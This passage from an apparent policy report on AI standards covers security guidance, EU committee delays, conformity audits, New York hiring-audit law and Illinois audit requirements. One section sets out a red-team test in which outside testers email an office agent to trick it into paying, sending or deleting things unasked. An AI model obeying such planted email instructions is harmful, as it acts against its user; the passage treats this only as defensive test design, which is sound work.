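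ISO/IEC 27090 will offer international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It will not set requirements, even after publication, but it could help committees describe threats in the same words. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before naming it in a contract.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for developers who want to prevent model theft, each tied to a type of attacker. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer at level 5 should be able to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report is a research proposal, not a standard, and it covers theft of the model rather than deception of an agent. But unlike EN 304 223, it lets a buyer see which attackers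 a product is supposed to withstand.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the whole field, shares two authors with the RAND report. It calls for security standards to have a sound technical basis, cover the whole system and not just the model, and be revised regularly. Its priorities come from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. These experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, and specifications for top-tier "red teaming", in which testers play the attacker, second in cost-effectiveness.

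Some of the authors could profit if the field follows this advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security audits, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses all this, and RAND asked reviewers without such interests to check whether the method favoured the authors' companies. The three criteria are sensible, but wider scope and frequent revision mean more paid testing. A committee should therefore ask what each extra test would find.

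### A test clause with a named attacker

A committee can't test for security against everyone, but it can specify an attacker and require the system to withstand that one. An invented clause for the office agent might read:

"The laboratory shall appoint three testers who took no part in designing the agent. They may send email to the agent from outside the company and shall have no other access. They shall receive the agent's instructions, a description of its filters and a copy to practise on. They shall have 120 working hours, €5,000 of computing time and 2,000 messages to the agent under test, and may change their approach after each message. The agent fails if it pays, sends or deletes anything that the employee did not ask for. Testing stops at the first such action or when the testers reach any of these three limits. The laboratory shall report how much of each they used. With the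 same settings, the agent shall also complete 95% of 200 ordinary tasks."

The threat model determines the attacker's access. An employee who wants to misuse the agent can do much more than a stranger with an email address, so that threat would need a separate test with its own limit.

Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows the design. Suppliers tend to resist a requirement that makes this assumption, because real attackers don't receive a description of the filters. But attackers can buy the product and experiment, and former employees know how it works. A supplier that depends on secrecy would also have to replace the whole defence after one leak.

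The budget should reflect what an attack is worth. At €60 an hour for the testers' time, the whole effort costs €12,200. If the agent can pay out at most €500 before a person has to approve, a criminal who found a way in would have to use it against 25 companies to make a profit, which is easy if 1,000 companies have bought the agent. With a cap of €50, he would need 245. The budget should therefore grow with the number of customers and the size of the possible loss. It has to include computing time as well as testers' hours, because software can now do part of an attacker's work.

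Without a stopping rule, a laboratory that wants to please its client can give up early, and one that wants to look tough can continue until an attack succeeds. The first successful attack is enough for a verdict. The supplier will learn more if the testers continue, but the standard should keep that extra work separate from the pass-or-fail decision. After a repair, the testers need a new budget and the freedom to try different attacks. If they only resend the message that worked, the supplier can pass by blocking that message.

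Even a strict test of this kind supports only a modest claim. If the testers send 2,000 messages without success, the result bounds the success rate only for messages like theirs. If the laboratory counts teams instead, one team's failure is statistically compatible with a 95% success rate among equally good teams. To show that fewer than 10% of such teams would succeed, 29 teams would have to try and all fail. Nobody is likely to pay for 29 teams, so the standard should pair the clause with limits that hold even when the model is deceived, such as the cap on payments.

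Results will also depend on the testers' skill, which makes agreement between laboratories harder than in an ordinary test. The committee could give each team a reference agent with a weakness known only to the committee. A team that can't find the weakness within the budget would not be allowed to pass any product.

### Fast patches and slow approval

A supplier should repair a flaw quickly once attackers discover it, but should also test every change thoroughly if the product can kill someone. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in the triage model, and each hospital has a 2% chance of an attack in any week. If re-approval takes 12 weeks, more than one hospital in five will suffer an attack before the repair is approved. But a hurried repair could make the model miss patients in every hospital at once.

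EN 304 223 requires developers to provide security patches "where possible". It only recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and it doesn't define "major". In the guide's chatbot example, the operator patches the surrounding software every week and runs automatic tests to catch anything the patch breaks. For fraud detection, the guide adds gradual release and the ability to restore the old version. These are good practices, but the tests it describes cover security and function, not whether a patient with sepsis still gets an urgent rating.

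A standard can reduce the conflict by distinguishing patches by what they change. Replacing a faulty library that encrypts network traffic shouldn't alter any rating, and the supplier can confirm this by running the old and new versions on the same patients. Retraining the model to resist manipulated notes may alter any patient's rating. The supplier can agree with the regulator beforehand on tests and limits for such changes, as the FDA's change control plans allow.

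The operator can also reduce the danger while it waits. Where developers cannot provide an update, ETSI requires contingency plans, and the guide suggests isolating the system from the rest of the network and monitoring it more closely. These measures must also be checked for safety. If isolation stops the triage model from receiving blood pressure readings, it may be better for the hospital to switch the model off and have nurses work without it.

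Faster assessment would help as well. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to repeat an assessment throughout a system's life. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains that a model update or an unusual result can start a new cycle, in which software compares logs and test results with preset thresholds. The triage supplier could then learn within hours whether a patch has pushed the miss rate above 2%. Continuous auditing can't replace the testers in the clause above, because the thresholds cover only failures that somebody anticipated.

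The triage standard could then include an emergency clause, again with invented limits:

"The supplier may release a security change before the full safety test if the change does not alter the model, the ratings of 2,000 stored cases are identical before and after it, and each hospital can restore the previous version within one hour. The supplier shall complete the full test within 30 days or withdraw the change."

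A retrained model would never qualify, so a hospital facing an attack on the model itself would have to isolate it or switch it off. The deadline exists because a supplier has little reason to finish the test once its emergency patch seems to work. If withdrawing the patch would reopen the flaw, the hospital should stop using the model until the supplier has a repaired and tested version.

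## Getting a draft agreed: members, time and public access

The emergency clause for the triage model contains three numbers: 2,000 stored cases, one hour to restore the old version and 30 days to finish the safety test. A single author can choose these numbers in an afternoon, but a committee has to agree on each one, and its members may include a supplier that needs two hours to restore the old version and a hospital that can't wait that long.

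### How consensus leads to vague text

ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. The convenor, who chairs the working group that writes the draft, judges whether an objection is serious enough to delay it.

National bodies then vote. ISO adopts a draft only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft that the other 22 support. A convenor therefore has good reason to remove anything a determined minority dislikes, especially numerical requirements, which attract more opposition than descriptive ones.

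In a hypothetical example, a committee is discussing what share of critical patients a triage model may miss. Emergency physicians won't accept more than 2%. One supplier's model misses 3%, so that company opposes any lower limit. Another supplier's model misses 0.8%, and it argues for 1%, which would also shut out its rival. Hospital managers oppose 1% because suppliers could meet it by raising more alarms. The members can't agree on a number, but they all accept "an appropriate miss rate". The physicians expect auditors to read this as 2%, and the first supplier expects them to read it as 3%. An auditor who probably knows less about triage than the committee members must then settle their disagreement.

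Vague wording is easier to defend when members have no evidence, as with the office agent's error rate. But the standard can still require suppliers to measure and publish the rate, so that the committee has data when it revises the text.

### What a convenor can do

A convenor can have members agree on the test before the threshold. Members who argue over whether the threshold should be 2% or 3% may be counting different patients, such as those with complete records and those with missing readings. Once they agree on a test, they can use it to assess several models, and nurses working without a model, before they discuss the threshold.

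Suppliers who know their own results may argue for a limit just above them. To prevent this, the convenor can ask the committee to agree on a rule for setting the limit, such as "half the miss rate of nurses working without the model", before the results arrive. Members find it harder to oppose a rule when they don't yet know whom it will hurt.

Members can also try to break the deadlock by defining classes. A class 1 model might be allowed to miss no more than 1% of critical patients and a class 2 model no more than 3%, with the class printed on the certificate. Both suppliers could then sell their products, and hospitals could see the difference. If the physicians reply that nobody should sell a class 2 model, the members at least know what they disagree about, and can put that question to a vote or leave it to the regulator.

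If the committee can't agree on a number, the convenor can record the rejected values and the reason for each rejection in an informative annex, since outsiders can't read the minutes. An auditor who reads that the committee considered 5% and found it too dangerous can hold a supplier to that, even though the main text only uses the word "appropriate". The committee that writes the triage profile can also start from these values. The annex should give reasons without names, because the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC experts restricts them from revealing who said what.

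The convenor can also decide that one company's objection doesn't amount to sustained opposition and send the draft to a vote. This is legitimate, but it may fail if the company has persuaded several national bodies to object.

### The European programme and its missed dates

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and the committee missed that too, as the European Parliament's research service records.

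The table shows how far the main drafts had come in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Part of the AI Act | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Article 17 | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
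| prEN 18228, risk management | Article 9 | Working group still dealing with objections to the clause on the risk process |
| Two drafts on datasets and bias | Article 10 | Working drafts expected in December |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Article 12 | Three-month international ballot about to open |
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | New scope approved, drafting under way |
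| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | New scope approved, drafting under way |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Article 15 | With the committee's leaders and the Commission for a preview before enquiry |

By 21 October 2026, only EN 18286 was a published harmonised standard, and the Parliament's research service described the rest as under development. That description covers everything from a working draft to a text in its final vote, so a provider should check the committee's online catalogue before basing plans on any of them.

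Some of the delay came from legal requirements. The committee couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, because the European Commission had found that the standard's concept of risk and its objective were different from the law's. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

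The Commission can appoint outside consultants for such reviews, but it decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. They follow the consultants' checklist, which requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A committee that agrees on the word "appropriate" therefore risks having its draft fail the review. The checklist also calls for requirements that concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. That is hard to apply to a quality management standard, because Article 17 itself regulates how the provider runs its organisation.

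In autumn 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees all their work, stepped in twice. On 30 September it put on hold new projects outside the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments on the requested standards. In mid-October it allowed the committee to publish a draft without a formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive. It also told the committee to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.

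Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. The board had reason to act, but its measures have drawbacks. The formal vote is the national bodies' last chance to reject a draft, which the committee may change a great deal after the enquiry. Small drafting groups also favour people whose employers pay them to attend every meeting.

Legislators also gave the committee more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the postponement to missing standards and to delays in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that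 the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set time after it declared the standards and other support ready, but no later than the two new dates. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. This is better because providers can plan, and companies that want to postpone the law cannot do so by prolonging the committee's debates.

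The extra time may still be too short. The working group agreed unanimously on its draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025. The remaining steps took another year, and the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. At that pace, any draft that a working group had not finished by late November 2026 will miss the first legal date. Providers also need months to apply a standard once they have it.

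### Who sits on the committee

The choices in these standards, such as the triage model's alarm level, aren't purely technical. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained in 2025 that the public can't find out who makes them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK), sets out the complaint. JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' names and interests or its minutes, and Corporate Europe Observatory says big technology companies prevail.

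Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about the make-up of the membership. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it holds no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

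Both claims could be true. A self-employed adviser whose clients are AI companies might count as a consultant in the first survey and as an independent in the second. The experts who answered a questionnaire may also differ from those who didn't. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on an online platform that requires a login. Even there, the Commission says, an expert's entry shows only which national body appointed them.

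The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose their engineers. It also argued that companies are the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part.

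This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a weak one against disclosing them, because an engineer can name her employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Those organisations sell finished standards, and it is hard to see why a list of employers would reduce their sales. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has long worked on public mailing lists and printed its authors' affiliations.

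One advantage of confidential meetings is that an engineer can admit that a limit is achievable even if her employer opposes it. A committee could still protect her if it published its members' names and affiliations but not who said what.

European law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all of them follow JTC 21. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, while the environmental one mostly observes. All four can join the discussions, but this doesn't guarantee them influence, because only national bodies vote. The EU gives them a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for their standards work in all fields. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of attending still hold these organisations back.

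In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified its own role but that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't compel the Commission to do so, but it has at least one possible way. Its request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part, and a future request could oblige them to publish the members' affiliations.

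### Who may read the standard

National standards bodies sell most standards and use the income to fund their work. A small supplier has to buy each standard, and any others that standard refers to, before it can tell whether its product complies. Patients and journalists must also pay to find out what requirements the triage model had to meet.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment concerned access to documents and didn't abolish the standards bodies'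 copyright. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission over its disclosure of standards that contain their material. Their case also matters for AI because the planned logging standard is an ISO/IEC text.

The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On this reading, the public has had a right of access to EN 18286 since its citation but has no such right to the draft on risk management. The Ombudsman replied in her April letter that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its choices.

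The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the regulation would make certain standards cited in EU laws free to read and cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

Standards bodies that give their standards away need another source of money. ETSI publishes its standards for free, including EN 304 223 on AI security, and relies largely on membership fees. Companies pay much of that money, and a body that depends on companies for funding may listen to them more closely. Public funding would avoid this problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for it.

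### Other ways to a text

NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to shorten the first stage, when a committee has no text to discuss. NIST gathers comments from anyone, writes a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards body, which then follows its usual procedure. People who can't spend three years on a committee can contribute by sending NIST short written comments. The ballots still take as long as before, and members can still replace a numerical requirement with a vague word such as "appropriate".

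Other procedures shorten the later stages. ETSI first issued its AI security requirements as a technical specification, and ISO issued a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles. Companies can try these documents before the committee makes the text permanent, but they may build their products around the first version and then resist corrections.

A code of practice avoids national votes. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI models in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened a separate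 inquiry in February 2026 and asked how the Commission was deciding whether to give the code "general validity" through an implementing act.

The code was still vague, because the experts saved time by leaving out details that somebody had to work out later. For example, one commitment requires companies to give "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for risk and to take "appropriate measures" to promote a balanced approach to risk. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret that commitment, using legal analysis, practice from other safety-critical industries and a checklist.

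The owner of a private standard can decide without consensus. The large payment card companies founded a council that owns PCI DSS, a standard for protecting card data, and merchants comply because their contracts require it. Insurers could set a similar standard for office agents and base the limits on their own claims records. But a private owner answers to its paying customers. An insurer will care more about a forged invoice, because it has to pay for the loss, than about an email that embarrasses an employee.

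The AI Act also lets the Commission write the rules itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver or deliver something inadequate. It can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It values the knowledge that industry brings to a committee. But a prepared fallback would give the convenor more leverage, because members who block every number would know that officials might choose one without them.

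Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) proposes that the government institutes that test advanced AI play a larger part in developing standards. They have their own technical experts, a mandate to work internationally and the standing to bring companies and researchers together. Fort considers three groupings: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI by ten countries and the EU; a track that includes both the United States and China; and a process open to every country. The first could probably agree fastest, but countries outside it would have little reason to accept the result. The second would cover most developers of the most capable models, but the two rivals might not be able to agree. The third would have the most legitimacy but take the longest. Fort recommends running all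 three in parallel and relying on the institutes to keep them consistent.

The institutes' expertise is a better reason to involve them than their independence. They need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and governments can change their purpose, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 when they dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. But they can do the measuring that committees tend to skip. Three of them, for example, traced a gap in a model's mathematics scores to their own software, and this kind of work has to be done before anyone sets a threshold. An institute could develop a test for office agents in this way, try it in several laboratories and give it to a committee as a zero draft. It has no special authority to decide how many critical patients a triage model may miss, so doctors, patients and regulators should make that choice in public.

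## Checking that a product or organisation complies

If a standard allows a triage model to miss at most 2% of critical patients, someone has to check whether a particular model stays within that limit. Standards bodies call this conformity assessment. It is first-party assessment when the maker does it, second-party when a customer does it, and third-party when an independent body does it.

A maker knows its own product best and can check it fastest, but it loses sales if it finds a failure. A customer has more reason to look for faults, but a small hospital, unlike a large hospital group, has no engineers to send to the supplier. Customers also duplicate a lot of work if fifty of them each run the same audit. An independent body can check once on behalf of every buyer.

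Bisconti and Galisai describe the European routes as ranging from internal control by the provider to full quality assurance with outside involvement. Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can normally assess itself. The triage supplier will usually need a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has authorised to carry out legally required checks. Nobody has to assess an ordinary office agent unless a customer insists.

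### What accreditation and certificates cover

Anyone can set up as a certifier and issue certificates. Accreditation is an official confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. An accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures and staff records, watches some of its audits, and can withdraw its approval. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, and Britain has UKAS. Accreditation covers particular kinds of work, so a certifier accredited for ISO 9001 may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

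A certificate names an organisation, a standard, the sites and activities covered, and an expiry date. Management-system certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Buyers should read the scope first. In an invented example, the triage supplier holds a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "development of appointment software, Lyon office", but a team in another city builds the triage model, so the certificate does not cover that work.

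Even if the scope includes the triage team, the certificate shows only that auditors found a working system for managing AI. They may have reached that conclusion without running the model, so the certificate is not direct evidence about the model. ISO (2025) notes that such an audit can form part of a wider certification scheme for products, but the product itself still has to be examined under that scheme.

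A company with an approved quality system can still sell products that don't comply. In 2010 inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system for years. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier had no general duty to test implants, make surprise visits or inspect business records, but that it had to act on signs of trouble. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

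### One clause at three depths

Suppose an auditor has to check whether the triage model misses at most 2% of critical patients in each age group, as the clause requires. A patient who receives no rating counts as a miss. The figures in this example are invented.

She begins by reading the records. The supplier's report shows no misses among 150 critical patients over 80, just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. The physicians judged the cases without seeing the ratings, the test came before the release, and the version number matches the product on sale, so she finds that the product meets the clause.

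If she re-runs the test, she gets a different result. The supplier's data contain 156 critical patients over 80, but its scoring software silently dropped six because the model gave them no rating. Under the clause, those six count as misses, so the miss rate is 3.8% and the model fails. A careful reader might have caught this from the records, but only if the records listed all 156 patients.

The supplier then repairs the model, which now rates all 156 correctly. The auditor goes to a hospital that is running the model without showing nurses its ratings. In one month, the model rates 1,400 of 8,000 patients as urgent and 6,600 as non-urgent. Of the urgent group, 360 turn out to be critical. The auditor draws a random tenth of the non-urgent group, and three physicians review what happened to those 660 patients. They find four who were critical, which suggests about 40 in the whole group.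 The model has therefore missed about 40 of 400 critical patients, or 10%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but even 3% is over the limit.

The cause is the hospital's own software, which sends the model each patient's first blood pressure reading and omits later, worse ones. The test records contained every reading, so repeating the tests on them would never have exposed the fault.

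| | Reading the records | Re-running the test | Sampling hospital cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Test plan, results, version history, interviews with staff | The version on sale, the test data and the scoring software | Records of all arrivals, the model's logs and patients' later outcomes |
| Staff time | 2 days | 10 days | 35 days, of which physicians supply 21 |
| What it can miss | Errors in the data or software behind a tidy report | Differences between the test data and real patients | Faults at other hospitals, rare dangers, and deliberate attacks |

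Physicians' time accounts for most of the cost of the hospital sample. Three physicians each spend five minutes on each of 660 cases, for a total of 165 hours. Checking the limit separately for patients over 80 would take a larger sample of that group.

A standard should specify the depth of audit for each clause. Otherwise, a certifier that quotes two days for an audit will usually win the supplier's business over one that quotes ten. For a triage model, an auditor could reasonably read the records for every clause, re-run the tests for clauses that protect patients' lives, and sample cases at a few hospitals before nurses start relying on the model. Suppliers can reduce the cost of an audit by organising their evidence. Bisconti and Galisai propose a standard portfolio with an index, a table linking each piece of evidence to a legal provision, and a log of changes.

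### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was an early adopter of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers had done about five months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to act like job seekers. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers then verified their findings. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

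The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

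The audits had no pass mark either. They reported an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the figure.

Of 386 published ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Most tools may be fair, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study based on interviews, found that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors believed that many of the tools on the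 market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8.

Auditors also had to work out their own methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's training data or software.

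The city's enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. It relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. The state comptroller has since audited the city's enforcement and found it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

A drafter can avoid most of these problems. A standard can define its scope by facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the software ranks applicants. It can also set a limit, require vendors to give auditors access, and require auditors to send every report, including those on failed audits, to a public register.

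### Who is competent to audit AI

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, and accreditation bodies can use it when assessing a certifier.

The final draft required the audit team to understand both the AI technology and its application, such as language processing in healthcare. ISO recognised in the draft that one person may not have all this knowledge, so a certifier can assemble a team. An expert on language models might know how to check the triage model's calibration but not know that a normal blood pressure can be a warning sign in an elderly patient whose pressure is usually high. An emergency physician would know this, but might not think to ask whether the training data included any of the test patients.

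People who know both subjects are scarce, though their number is hard to estimate because public registers list certifiers and not the specialists they employ. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes "a new certification market", and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because countries were slow to appoint assessment bodies. Shared methods are also missing, so each competent team has to devise its own. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems seventh among their most important priorities.

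The standard also has a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take. In the final draft, the calculation starts from the number of people who work on the client's AI and then adjusts for other factors. Starting from headcount makes sense for auditing an organisation, but it is a poor guide to the harm a product can do, because five engineers can build a triage model for 200 hospitals.

### When the audited company pays

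The client chooses and pays its certifier, so a certifier that fails a client may lose next year's fee. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't change this arrangement, but it deals with part of the conflict of interest. Under the final draft, a certifier may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management and then certify that client. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It may point out room for improvement, provided it doesn't recommend a specific solution.

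Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others re-measure some of the emissions. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

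The same remedy applies to AI, although AI safety is harder to re-measure than pollution. An accreditation body could assign certifiers, collect the fees and have a second team re-run a sample of tests. Independent certifiers are harder to find in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them or, like the staff of Irregular, sell services to those companies.

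### Laws that require an audit but name no standard

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that build the most powerful AI models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act, SB 315, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon. It therefore does not cover the triage model or the obstacle detector, but it may cover the company that supplies the office agent's underlying model.

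From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the act. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

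The act doesn't name a technical standard. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from finance, where it refers to rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. Financial auditors also have accounting rules that define correct accounts, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company complied with its framework even if the thresholds in it were too lenient.

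An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but let developers make them read documents on site and restrict their note-taking. Auditors and developers could not hold financial interests in each other, and payment could not depend on the audit's result. As in Gujarat's usual system, though, the developer would choose the auditor. The final act lets the state charge developers fees to cover its administrative costs, and legislators could use a similar charge to fund state-assigned auditors.

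California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill named no standard, because each body would propose its own plan for keeping risk acceptable. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 text set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it does not specify what auditors should measure. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so the current text and status of both may differ from this description.

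The federal government has relied on a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's commitments, but no technical standard for the auditor to apply.

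Standards bodies have little time to fill this gap before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Certifiers already use ISO/IEC 42001, but it sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. A short technical specification for each duty would be more useful. For example, Illinois requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A specification could require them to state which of RAND's five security levels they claim to meet, and list the evidence an auditor needs for each level.

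## Finding out whether a standard reduces harm

To judge whether a standard reduces harm, evaluators have to find out whether suppliers adopted it, whether they changed their practice, and whether harm fell because of it. Audits alone are not enough, because an AI triage model in a hospital can pass every one while patients die in waiting rooms as often as before. Nurses may already have been catching the errors that the standard prevents, or the deaths may come from a hazard that the standard's committee overlooked.

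Adoption is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't establish the rest, though people often treat it as if it did. A count of certificates doesn't show whether a supplier started testing its model by age group or only refiled results from tests it had run for years. The study of New York's hiring audits counted published reports, not cases of discrimination. Even a real change of practice may not reduce harm if it only gives employees more warnings to dismiss.

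### Who applies for a certificate

Suppose 1,000 companies use office agents. In one year, 2% of the 200 most careful companies have a serious incident, compared with 6% of the other 800. The 200 careful companies then all get certified without changing anything. If the rates stay the same, certified companies will be a third as likely as the rest to have a serious incident, even though the standard has prevented none.

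Certified suppliers may cause less harm because careful suppliers are more likely to apply, which researchers call a selection effect. The treatment effect is the change that the standard itself causes. A hospital choosing a supplier can benefit from either, since a certificate that only careful suppliers bother to get still helps it find one. A legislature deciding whether to make the standard compulsory needs to know the treatment effect, because the selection effect disappears once careless suppliers get certificates too.

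Selection can also make a standard that works look useless, if companies with bad records seek certificates to reassure their customers.

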